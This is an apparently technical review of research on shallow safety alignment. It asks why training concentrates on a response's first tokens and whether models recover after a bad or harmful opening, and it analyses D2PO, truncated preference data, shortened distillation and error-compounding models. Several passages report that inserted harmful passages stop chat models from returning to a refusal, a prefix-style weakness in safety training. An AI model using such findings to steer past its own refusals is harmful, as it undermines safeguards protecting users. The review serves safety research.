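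### Autoregressive consistency

Young's analysis doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which has no reward. Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation for SFT and DPO based on the model's confidence.

A network produces a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If the model gives a demonstrated token probability p, the gradient of that token's log probability with respect to the logits has a length between 1 − p and √2 × (1 − p). A token that the model already predicts with probability 0.99 therefore adds almost nothing to the training signal. Base models readily continue refusals, so they may already predict most of the later tokens in a refusal with high probability.

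Lyu and colleagues call a base model autoregressively consistent on a set of responses if, for every response and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c after which the model gives each remaining token a probability above 1 − ε. They assume that this holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers in the alignment data. The definition is very weak for a finite response, because t_c could be the last position. The explanation works only if t_c comes within the first few tokens.

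Their proof has four steps:

1. If one token has probability above 1 − ε, the derivative of the softmax function has a norm below √(2ε), so changing the logits barely changes the probabilities.
2. If C bounds how strongly the logits respond to the weights, the gradient of the whole next-token distribution is below C√(2ε).
3. The terms after t_c in the SFT and DPO gradients are therefore also of order √ε.
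4. One training step changes the later distributions only slightly, which leaves the model consistent with a slightly larger ε. The argument then repeats for the next step.

After K steps, the distributions past t_c are still within a chosen distance ε₂ of the base model's, provided that the learning rate η satisfies

η ≤ (√(ε₀ + ε₂) − √ε₀) / (αKG).

Here ε₀ is the initial ε, G is an upper bound on the size of the loss gradient, and α depends on C and on how sharply the distributions curve as the weights change.

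This condition limits how far the weights can move in total, which makes the theorem less informative about real training. With ε₂ = 0.01, if the logits at early positions respond to the weights no more strongly than the bound C for later ones, no early probability can change by more than about 0.14. Safety training often changes the chance of refusal far more than that. The theorem can apply to such a run only if the early logits are much more sensitive to the weights than C, and Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds at the early positions.

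The consistency assumption is also much stronger than their data support. The measured average next-token probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, which they describe as support for a "soft empirical analogue" of the assumption. They point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings can express the same refusal. This is reasonable as a claim about behaviour, but at ε = 0.5 the bound in the second step is just C, so it no longer limits the gradient to less than C. At that average probability, the gradient on the logits has an average length of at least 0.5, compared with a maximum of about 1.4 for any token. A refusal can have hundreds of later tokens, which together might well produce a larger gradient than the first five. Much of that later gradient would probably teach the model one particular wording of a refusal it was already going to write.

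Other studies support individual parts of the explanation. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measured the gradient of each token's log probability during preference training that started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. A few tokens had large gradients and most had small ones. Throughout training, gradient size correlated strongly and negatively with the model's confidence in the token, in both preferred and rejected responses. Training only on the less confident tokens gave better results on two chat benchmarks than training on all of them. But less confident tokens can occur anywhere in a response. In one of the paper's examples, the first digit of a number in the middle of an answer may be uncertain while the second is easy to predict.

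*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) supports the link between position and confidence. It measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, which usually fell as the response grew longer in both Llama-3-70B and its aligned version. An experiment with substituted prefixes suggested that the fall comes largely from the model conditioning on its own earlier text, separately from alignment. Unexpected text made the branching factor rise again. A model may therefore be less confident just after a supplied harmful passage than in the middle of its own refusal, so training on the tokens just after that passage could produce a stronger signal.

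Lyu and colleagues also inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue, to see whether it would return to refusing. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it failed to do so in more than 75% of cases, and longer passages generally raised the failure rate. After further supervised fine-tuning on ordinary refusals, the Llama model still failed in 76.6% of cases with 25-token passages and 85.8% with 100-token passages.

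The scoring was crude, since a continuation counted as a failure if its first 50 tokens contained none of a list of refusal phrases. A model that refused in other words or wandered off topic would also have failed. Even so, the result suggests that the model's "consistency" is mainly with the most recent text, because a model that stayed consistent with the whole response would often have returned to the refusal. The experiment measured only behaviour, so it doesn't test the gradient explanation. Qi and colleagues had earlier suggested a simpler explanation for the failures after further fine-tuning, namely that none of the demonstrations showed a refusal after harmful text.

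*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* attributes the weak signal at later positions to longer chains of dependency diluting the gradient. This explanation is less convincing, because a transformer can attend directly to any earlier token, and the number of layers between input and output is the same at every position. The paper defines a gradient size for each position but doesn't show measurements of how it varies across positions.

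### Where the explanations agree and differ

Young and Lyu et al. each explain how training can neglect later positions without any explicit weighting. Their explanations overlap when the model is very confident. If a model gives one token a probability of 1 − ε, the variance in forecast harm across its possible choices at that position is at most ε. Harm information there is therefore low, even if a different token would have rescued the response.

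SFT can still produce a gradient past the harm horizon, where the expected harm gradient in RLHF is zero. The model may still be unsure which of several phrases comes next, and the SFT loss depends on the exact wording. A large SFT gradient on late tokens is therefore no evidence that the model is learning to recover.

DPO falls between the two. Young says the analysis covers it, and in theory DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with a matching reward. But DPO trains on fixed pairs, so if the rejected response is a harmful answer, the loss includes tokens deep inside that answer, even if the model would never write its opening. Rare prefixes are therefore less of a problem for DPO than for RLHF. However, DPO mainly makes the next harmful token less likely and doesn't show the model what to write instead, so the probability may move to another harmful wording.

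The choice of training method matters in practice when recovery is initially very unlikely. Suppose a model begins a refusal after a certain harmful prefix with probability 0.001. Reinforcement learning that starts from this prefix doesn't depend on the model reaching it, but about 999 of every 1,000 samples will still contain no refusal at that point. A recovery example supplies the harmful prefix and demonstrates the refusal, and its gradient on the logits has length at least 0.999 at the first token of the refusal. The model's confidence in the harmful continuation weakens the signal in ordinary training, but it makes this gradient almost as large as it can be.

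## Objectives that favour early tokens on purpose, and what later tokens learn

Some developers concentrate the training signal on early tokens because they expect better results or because short responses take less compute to generate. One design gives each token a smaller weight than the one before it. Another cuts off the ends of the responses in a preference dataset, and a third stops the model's own responses early during training. Each has matched or beaten ordinary training on some standard benchmarks. These benchmarks score complete responses, so the later parts must have been good enough even though training gave them little or no signal.

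There are two likely reasons. The starting model may already have been able to continue a good opening, or training on early tokens may have changed later predictions through the shared weights. In the first case, the trained model is no better than the starting model at recovering from a bad opening. In the second, it might be better, depending on what it learned from the early tokens.

### Weights that shrink with position

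Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, modified DPO so that later tokens count for less. They call the method D2PO. It gives each response the score

score(y) = β Σₜ γᵗ log [π(yₜ | x, y<t) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y<t)]

and minimises −log σ(score(preferred) − score(rejected)), where π is the model in training and π_ref the reference model. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. With γ = 0.98, the value they recommend, the weight halves about every 34 tokens. The first 100 tokens of a long response carry about 87% of the total weight, and token 200 has under 2% of the weight of the first. In a response of 700 tokens, the last 500 together have less than 2% of the total.

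Two measurements motivated the design. Shao and colleagues compared three chat models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral-NeMo 12B) with versions they had trained further with DPO. The KL divergence between the two versions of each model was largest at the first tokens and declined with position. The models also gave later tokens higher probabilities, up to about 0.9, which Shao and colleagues took to mean that those tokens were already accurate and had little room to improve.

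Neither measurement is a strong reason to neglect later tokens, because the token positions where DPO changed the models may not be where a change would help most, and a model can be confident halfway through a mistaken proof.

They also offer a theoretical argument, an upper bound on the reward that a model trained with decay could lose compared with the best possible model. Let H be the number of positions, R the largest reward per token, S the total weight 1 + γ + … + γᴴ⁻¹, and d the average total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions. The bound is then

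2R(H − S + S²d).

One part of the bound falls as γ rises and the other grows, so Shao and colleagues conclude that the best γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. That doesn't follow in general. For a fixed d, the bound is smallest at S = 1/(2d), and if d is below 1/(2H), no decay is best. A γ of 0.98 is optimal when d is about 0.01. With 2,000 positions, the bound is then 3,950R, which guarantees almost nothing because no two models can differ by more than 4,000R.

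The case for D2PO therefore depends on the experiments. The table compares it with DPO at two values of β, using responses that the starting models generated. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are sets of instructions on which a judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. The scores are win rates in percent, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

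| Model and benchmark | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | D2PO, γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 47.6 | 49.9 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 42.4 | 45.2 | 47.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval 2 | 53.4 | 57.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Arena-Hard | 56.7 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Mistral-NeMo 12B, AlpacaEval 2 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 62.1 |
| Mistral-NeMo 12B, Arena-Hard | 59.0 | 63.6 | 62.3 |

The paper's main comparison uses β = 0.1 for both D2PO and DPO, and D2PO scores 6.5 points higher on average. The appendix reports results for DPO with β = 0.01, where D2PO's average lead is only 2.2 points and DPO scores higher in one of the six cases.

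The choice of β matters here because D2PO also effectively lowers it. By default, Shao and colleagues count positions from the start of the prompt. After a prompt of 114 tokens, the first response token has a weight of about 0.1, which is equivalent to cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01. A lower β lets the model move further from the reference model before the training signal fades. When they counted from the start of the response instead, D2PO still beat DPO with β = 0.1 but did much worse than in its default form. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from the smaller total weight. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) avoids this problem by rescaling its token weights to always add up to the length of the response.

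The same problem affects the test of γ above 1, which puts more weight on later tokens. Shao and colleagues found that this hurt performance and took it as evidence that early tokens are crucial. With γ = 1.01, however, token 500 has about 143 times the weight of the first token, so even a small change in the model can produce a very large score difference and eliminate the training signal. This appears to have happened, since the three models scored 28.1, 43.7 and 44.2 on Arena-Hard, close to their scores before any training (27.6, 44.1 and 46.5). At γ = 1.02, training collapsed for Gemma and Mistral. These runs therefore provide little evidence about whether later tokens are useful to train on.

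Training on only the start of each response, at full weight, also gave poor results. Gemma scored 54.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 57.4 on Arena-Hard, about the same as DPO with β = 0.1 and well below D2PO. With a power-law decay, whose weights shrink much more slowly at late positions, it scored 57.7 and 71.2, with longer answers. The small weights on later tokens may therefore have helped, although these variants also differ in total weight.

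Shao and colleagues did not test recovery, since the model starts from a clean prompt in all their evaluations. These were chat benchmarks, questions on mathematics, knowledge and common sense, and human ratings of 200 pairs of answers from each chat benchmark. The mathematics results show that weak training on late tokens didn't ruin long answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, Llama scored 72.0 after D2PO and 70.5 after DPO, down from 78.5 before either.

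Token position may also be a proxy for the model's uncertainty. When Yoon and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model only on the tokens it was less confident about, 40 to 45% of the total, it scored 28.9 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.3 for a random selection of the same size. For recovery, selecting tokens by confidence is a more promising way to concentrate the training signal than selecting them by position, because the first token of a return to the intended behaviour is usually one to which the model gave a low probability. The selection would therefore keep that token even at position 300.

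### Preference data without the endings

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both responses in each preference pair after a fixed share of their tokens and trained only on the tokens before the cut. The DPO loss stays the same, so this is equivalent to giving tokens a weight of one before the cut and zero after it. They trained reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and tested how often these preferred the better of two responses in the RewardBench benchmark. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the Skywork dataset.

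| Test and training data | Full | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| Reward model, UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| Reward model, RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| Reward model, SHP (written by people) | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |
| DPO model, AlpacaEval 2 | 24.90 | 25.19 | 24.85 | 23.51 | 21.13 |

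Before DPO, the Llama model scored 21.45 on AlpacaEval 2. Training on the first 50% or 40% of each response kept the whole gain from training on full responses, the first third kept about 60% of it, and the first quarter kept none. The other datasets contain text from language models, which might show its quality early only because of how such models write, but the pattern was similar in SHP, where people wrote the responses.

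Some large shifts don't show in the totals. With Skywork data cut to 40%, the reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while its accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. Accuracy on safety questions hardly changed, falling from 82.2% with full responses to 80.3% with only the first quarter of each. This would be expected if safe and unsafe responses usually differ from the first sentence onward.

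The experiment shows that early text usually predicts which response people will prefer. But a response that starts well and goes wrong in its second half looks fine when truncated, and so does one that makes a mistake and later corrects it. A dataset can contain enough pairs with such responses to teach recovery, even if they have little effect on average accuracy, but truncation removes the text that would teach it.

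Qi, Qiu and colleagues also deliberately built a system with shallow alignment. A DPO-trained Llama 3 model wrote the first t tokens of each response, and the supervised model it was trained from wrote the rest. On 1,000 ordinary instructions, this gave a better balance between reward score and KL divergence than blending the two models' predictions at every position. After token t, the system is just the supervised model, so it can correct a late mistake only as well as that model can. Good scores on this kind of benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a system can recover.

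In discussing their own results, Qi, Qiu and colleagues warn that training on truncated data is shallow alignment, which may raise scores while moving the model further from what people value.

### Distillation from shortened responses

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and a teacher model scores each of its tokens. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, stop each training response after H tokens. Their update is the average of

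r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + … + r_H s_H, where rₜ = log [P_teacher(yₜ | x, y<t) / P_student(yₜ | x, y<t)]

and sₜ is the score function, the direction in the weights that makes token yₜ more likely. Training therefore raises the probability of tokens that are more likely under the teacher than under the student, and lowers the others. Each token has its own score, so the method doesn't need a final answer.

Their first reason for stopping early is that reasoning models write very long responses, which take a lot of computation to train on. The second is that the teacher must judge text that the student wrote, and its judgements may become less reliable as that text becomes less like what the teacher would write. On 500 mathematics questions, the divergence between teacher and student increased with position in the response. When Zhang, Chai and colleagues trained on one tenth of the response at a time,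 early and middle segments helped most, and some late segments made the student worse than it was before training.

Two students with 1.5 billion parameters each were trained on mathematics problems, then wrote full responses to three sets of competition problems. When trained at 10% of the maximum length, the first student averaged 74.1, compared with 73.0 after full-length training, and the second averaged 53.3, compared with 54.8. The shorter training took a little over five hours for each student, instead of 39.6 hours for the first and 29.7 for the second.

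On AIME 2024, one of the three problem sets, the second student scored 28.5 before training and its teacher scored 51.3, according to an independent evaluation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). After training on 10% of the maximum length, the student scored 50.7. The test settings may differ slightly, but the student clearly closed most of the gap.

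Two details limit what this result implies for front-loaded alignment training. The 10% refers to a maximum of 15,360 tokens, so each training response could still run to 1,536 tokens, longer than most complete chat answers. Differences of about a point are also probably noise. *Prefix-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared limits of 5,000 and 7,168 tokens for three student-teacher pairs. The averages over five benchmarks differed by at most 1.4 points, but scores on single benchmarks moved by as much as seven points, some up and some down.

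An earlier paper, *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used much shorter openings to train the base model Qwen3-8B-Base to imitate Qwen3-8B. The base model scored 5.2 on AIME 2024 before training, 30.8 after training on the first 256 tokens of each response, 39.2 after training on the first 2,048, and 44.2 after training on full responses of up to 16,384 tokens. More than half of the gain came from training on under 2% of the maximum length, but the rest required training on more of the response.

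They also compared training on different stretches of 1,024 tokens. After 30 steps, training on the first stretch gave a student score of 34.8, compared with 16.0 for the second stretch and 23.8 for the last. Even training on only the last stretch improved the complete solution considerably, so learning can also spread towards the beginning.

Early tokens may not always deserve the most weight. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (2026) uses a teacher that is the same model as the student, but with a different prompt. The teacher's suggestions were less reliable at early positions, and the method gives later tokens more weight.

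### Signs that later positions change too

This kind of training could help just by improving the student's opening, without changing anything at later positions. Zhang, Chai and colleagues tested this by giving the untrained student openings written by the teacher, 256 for each AIME 2024 problem. Accuracy rose only modestly, far less than after training on openings of the same length, so the student's difficulty was not only with the opening.

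They then gave the same openings to the student they had trained on the first 10%. It did equally well with or without them, whatever their length. Together, the two tests compare how a trained and an untrained student continue from the same kind of text, and the trained one does much better. When the opening is at least as long as the trained portion, the student writes only at positions that received no training signal. This is the clearest evidence in any of these papers that training on early tokens improves what a model does later.

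Zhang, Yang and colleagues got a different result from the first of these tests. Their untrained students improved sharply when they continued from the teacher's first few thousand tokens. The results may differ because these students were base models that had never learned to write long reasoning, so the teacher's opening gave them a method to follow, whereas the student in the other experiment was already a reasoning model.

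Measurements of the student models' predictions also suggest that training on early tokens carries over to later ones. *O²PD* (2026) applied the distillation loss only to the first 20% of each response, with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The overlap between the two models' most likely next tokens also rose in the remaining 80%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter student on the first 1,024 tokens. Its loss fell on later tokens too, mostly on those just after the first 1,024 and hardly at all near the end.

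Both of these measurements use responses the student generates as it trains, so the text changes too. The student might agree more with its teacher at later positions because it now reaches easier text. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) removed this possibility by measuring agreement on a fixed set of prefixes, recorded from the student before training. The average KL divergence between student and teacher on these prefixes fell from 0.774 to 0.548 after 20 training steps and to 0.448 after 40.

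By then, 99% of the recorded prefixes had become less likely under the student than they were at the start. This is not very surprising, because almost any training lowers the probability of most long texts that a model wrote beforehand. Still, the student improved on prefixes that it would practically never write again word for word, so a model doesn't have to revisit an exact prefix to learn what to do after it. But these prefixes were ordinary attempts at a problem, similar to the ones the student was training on, and the experiment didn't include prefixes of a kind that training never produced.

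Weaknesses transfer in the same way. When Zhang, Chai and colleagues used the weaker model to teach the stronger one, training on shortened responses lowered the stronger model's accuracy towards the weaker one's. A flaw in how a model handles the first part of a task could therefore spread to positions that the developer never trained.

### Where the transfer stops

The same researchers found a task in which training on only the earliest steps failed. A small transformer had to steer a point around an obstacle to a target within 50 steps, starting from a policy that headed for a different target. It never succeeded when trained on the first 10% or 20% of each path, but it succeeded 93% of the time when trained on the first 25% and 100% of the time when trained on full paths. According to Zhang, Chai and colleagues, a student trained on very short paths can learn the initial direction but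 not the later movements that take it past the obstacle.

This toy network had only a few small layers and had learned only this kind of steering, so it had much less to generalise from than a language model. The steering task is still a useful contrast with mathematics, because its early steps never show the manoeuvre that the later ones require. A mathematical solution uses the same methods throughout, such as splitting a problem into parts and checking each step, and the first 1,536 tokens probably show most of them.

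A model trained only on early tokens can still fail later in its response. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on the first 256 tokens of its responses to mathematics, science and coding questions. Its score on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 rose from 20.1 to 50.0. But on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, its score fell from 11.2 to 1.0, while full-length training raised it to 24.6. Random guessing among four options would score about 25, so most responses from the model trained on 256 tokens probably never reached a usable answer. Responses give the answer in the required form at the end, which the first 256 tokens would rarely include.

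In this smaller model, training on the first 1,024 tokens also increased the loss near the end of the response, the opposite of what happened in the 8-billion-parameter model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that early and late predictions compete for capacity in a small network. They also warn that training only on openings may neglect behaviours that usually appear later, such as refusals, calibration and self-correction. The resulting model, they say, could look well aligned at first and then deviate. Their experiments measured only accuracy, so these warnings remain predictions.

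A developer can save computation and still train the later positions by starting with short responses and lengthening them during training. Both teams tried this. Zhang, Yang and colleagues added 256 tokens at each step. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 23.6 on GPQA and their 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.0 on AIME 2024, both almost the same as with full-length training, for less than half the total computation. In the steering task, gradually lengthening the paths led to a 100% success rate.

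Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?*, instead stop each response at a random point and give the surviving later tokens more weight. If L is the maximum length, K the width of a block of tokens and p the probability that a response is allowed to run as far as token t, then

p = (L − K⌊(t − 1)/K⌋) / L,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and the token's weight is 1/p. With a maximum of 16,000 tokens and blocks of 1,000, for example, a response is allowed into the last block one time in 16, and tokens there have a weight of 16. On average, the gradient summed over all tokens is the same as with complete responses. This version generated 25 to 48% fewer tokens than full-length training, with similar accuracy. A fixed cut-off may save more, but it changes what the model is trained to do.

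### Whether recovery would carry over

Recovery could behave like the mathematics or like the steering task, depending on what the model is recovering from. A reasoning model working on a hard problem probably makes and corrects several mistakes in its first 1,536 tokens. Training on those tokens would then cover self-correction, which might well carry over to a mistake at token 8,000.

An aligned model almost never writes a harmful opening itself, so its own responses don't show how to refuse after one, and training on longer responses would not fix this. Some learning could still transfer through the shared weights, but the model would have to apply what it learned after a clean prompt to a very different prefix. None of the experiments on shortened training tested whether it can.

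A faulty opening can lower even a stronger model's accuracy. *O²PD* had the teacher continue from openings that the student had written for mathematics problems, and the teacher's accuracy fell as these openings grew longer. The teacher had not trained on shortened responses, so truncated training did not cause the drop. Good performance from a clean start is therefore a poor guide to performance after another model's mistakes.

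For a developer, then, where a correction occurs in a training response matters as much as the length of the trained portion. Suppose a 400-token training response starts badly and then returns to the intended behaviour. For each design, the table gives the weight of the first token of the correction relative to the first token of the response.

| Return begins at | D2PO, γ = 0.98 | Preference data cut at 50% | Distillation on the first 1,536 tokens |
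|---|---|---|---|
| Token 20 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| Token 150 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Token 300 | 0.002 | 0 | 1 |

D2PO would teach the model to recover from a bad first sentence, but it would teach very little about recovering from a bad first page. Distillation would cover all three cases only if the student's own responses contained these faults and the teacher's predictions favoured correcting them.

The same issue arises for agents that act over many steps. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) trains a student to choose single actions after histories recorded from a teacher, and gives early steps more weight because the student's own behaviour would have diverged less from the teacher's by then. Using recorded histories avoids running the environment during training, but it also means the student never practises repairing its own mistakes. Training also gives the least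 weight to late steps, where an agent is most likely to have a mistake to repair.

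## Estimating how errors grow with length

Research on imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert from demonstrations, provides formulas for how errors grow with length. For a language model, a step is one token, a state is the prompt plus the prefix, and the expert is the person or teacher model that wrote the demonstrations. The formulas help estimate how much the ability to recover matters. But each uses an error rate averaged over certain prefixes, so it can't be used to predict errors on other prefixes.

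### When one mistake spoils the rest

Suppose that, on the states the expert reaches, the learner's choice differs from the expert's at an average rate of e per step. Over T steps, that makes eT disagreements. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and a disagreement can spoil every step after it, then each disagreement costs at most T. The learner's total cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most

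eT × T = eT².

This quadratic bound comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). With T = 1,000 and e = 0.001, it equals 1,000, which is the maximum possible total loss over 1,000 steps. So the bound guarantees nothing here, even though the learner agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time.

No better bound holds for every problem. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

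T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2e)ᵀ⁺¹] / (4e) + 1/2.

For the same values of T and e, this gives about 284 mistakes. The formula applies to a sequence in which each slip switches all later outputs from right to wrong, or from wrong back to right. The number of mistakes grows almost quadratically at first, from about 5 in 100 steps to about 18 in 200. In very long sequences, the share of wrong outputs levels off at half.

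### Training on the learner's own states

The quadratic bound arises from exposure bias, since the learner trains only on the expert's states. To remove this mismatch, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the learner and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
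4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

They prove that any learner with error rate e on its own states has an extra cost of at most uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. With T = 1,000, e = 0.001 and u = 20, the bound is 20, compared with 1,000 before. If a single mistake can ruin everything that follows even with the expert in charge, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears.

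The comparison between 20 and 1,000 makes DAgger look slightly better than it should, because the two bounds measure e on different states. DAgger's bound uses the learner's own states, which include situations caused by its mistakes. Those may be harder, so e could well be higher there. DAgger's guarantee of finding a good learner also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

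Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart-racing game, more demonstrations from a human driver did not improve an ordinary imitator, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to get back from the edge of the track. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from some distance away and so never demonstrated how to get free. DAgger's learner got stuck during training too, but the expert supplied the right action for that situation, and the learner picked it up.

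On-policy distillation does something similar for language models. By the definition of u, this requires a teacher that can continue well after a student's mistake. In the *O²PD* experiment, the teacher's accuracy fell after longer student openings, which suggests that u is not always small.

### The argument that long responses are doomed

A better-known argument about length comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Let e be the probability that a token takes the response outside the set of correct answers. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun's slides gave the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as

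P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ,

If each token has an independent probability e of being an error, the probability that a response of n tokens contains no errors is (1 − e)^n. At e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 37%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the probability halves about every 70 tokens if e is 1%, and about every 700 if e is 0.1%.

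Miranda accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions: that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model can't recover from them. The formula doesn't need independence, though critics usually focus on it and LeCun himself called it a strong assumption (reported in Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). If e is the chance of leaving the correct set at a given token when no earlier token has done so, the chain rule gives the same product. The exponential decay comes from the other two assumptions.

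Dependence between errors can also make them more frequent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple recurrence in which every earlier error raises the chance of another. If the first step fails with probability q and the strength of the effect is c, step t fails with probability roughly q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. With q = 0.001 and c = 0.005, the failure rate at step 1,000 would be about 15%. The paper offers this as an intuition and doesn't fit c to any data.

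Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the constant error rate instead. They divide a response into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and n − k others that the context largely determines:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If e_non is close to zero, only the key tokens matter. For example, with an error rate of 1% on 20 key tokens and none elsewhere, a response of any length is correct 82% of the time.

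The estimate then depends on how k grows. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that k grows more slowly than n or stops growing, but they cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens are key. If that share stays fixed, k is proportional to n and the decay is still exponential, only slower. With 90 key tokens in 1,000 and the same 1% error rate, 40% of responses would be correct. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities on a single benchmark. Their model also doesn't include recovery. They expect the tokens after a serious error to stay consistent with it, which resembles the autoregressive consistency that Lyu and colleagues assume.

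The assumption that errors are irreversible is the easiest to refute. A LessWrong post, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, points out that a model reasoning in text can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance that the final answer is wrong can fall as the response gets longer. All the models tested in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) could correct at least some errors that experimenters inserted into their reasoning. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents also recover from some of their own errors.

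Some outcomes are irreversible, though. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats a response as harmful once it contains harmful content, whatever follows. If a model has already given usable instructions for a weapon, a later apology doesn't remove them. LeCun's formula is a reasonable model here if e is the rate at which tokens complete the harm, not the rate of all errors.

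### Adding a way back

A model with two states, on course and off course, shows how much recovery matters. At each token, a response that is on course slips with probability a, and one that is off course recovers with probability r. If it starts on course, the chance that it is off course after t tokens is

a / (a + r) × [1 − (1 − a − r)ᵗ].

Miranda proposes fitting such a model to measured success rates to see whether it describes real systems better than the exponential formula does. The table uses a slip rate of 0.001 and responses of 1,000 tokens.

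| Recovery rate per token | Off course at the end | Average number of tokens off course |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 368 |
| 0.001 | 43% | 284 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 83 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 19 |

The second row reproduces Kääriäinen's 284 mistakes, because a slip and a recovery are equally likely in that row. In the last row, an off-course stretch lasts 20 tokens on average, and the total of 19 is close to the bound of 20 calculated above with u = 20. With no recovery, the share of responses off course keeps rising towards 100% as responses get longer. With a recovery rate of 0.05, the share levels off at about 2% within the first hundred tokens.

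In every row, 63% of responses go off course at least once. For a mathematics problem with a checkable final answer, it may matter only whether the response is on course at the end. But the 2% is misleading when 20 tokens off course are enough to do damage.

Assuming a constant recovery rate is also optimistic. Lyu and colleagues found that models returned to a refusal less often after longer harmful passages, so the recovery rate probably falls the longer a response stays off course. Suppose that one error in ten is permanent and the model recovers from the others at the rate of 0.05. Then about 11% of responses are off course after 1,000 tokens and 63% after 10,000. The exponential argument therefore holds for long responses if its error rate includes only permanent errors. In very long responses, a small share of permanent errors can matter more than the average speed of recovery.

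### Safety depth as a Markov chain

The two-state model is a small Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) use larger chains in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* to study how deep into a response safety training should reach. They define safety depth as the position of the refusal in a training example.

Let the matrix Q hold the probabilities of moving between the states from which harm is still possible, and let the vector h hold the probability of stepping from each of them directly into harm. The chance of eventually reaching harm from each starting state is then

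(I − Q)⁻¹ h,

where I is the identity matrix. If there is only one such state, the formula becomes a race between harm and recovery. A response that is already off course, and at each token completes the harm with probability h or returns to a permanent refusal with probability r, ends in harm with probability h / (h + r). With r = 0.05 and h = 0.01, that is one time in six. A recovery rate that looks high in the table above can thus be too low if the harm comes quickly.

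The paper's main theorem gives the number of training updates after which refusal states become almost permanent, rather than a recommended depth in tokens. The formula for this number is the same at every depth, and the worked example gives 65 updates. Each update in that example makes the model more likely to stay in a refusal once it has begun one, but the chance of moving from an ordinary state into a refusal stays at 0.2. In terms of the two-state model, this training lowers the slip rate and leaves the recovery rate unchanged.

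Kao and colleagues also assume that a response containing a refusal never becomes harmful afterwards. Lyu and colleagues inserted harmful passages into refusals, and their results contradict this assumption for the models they tested.

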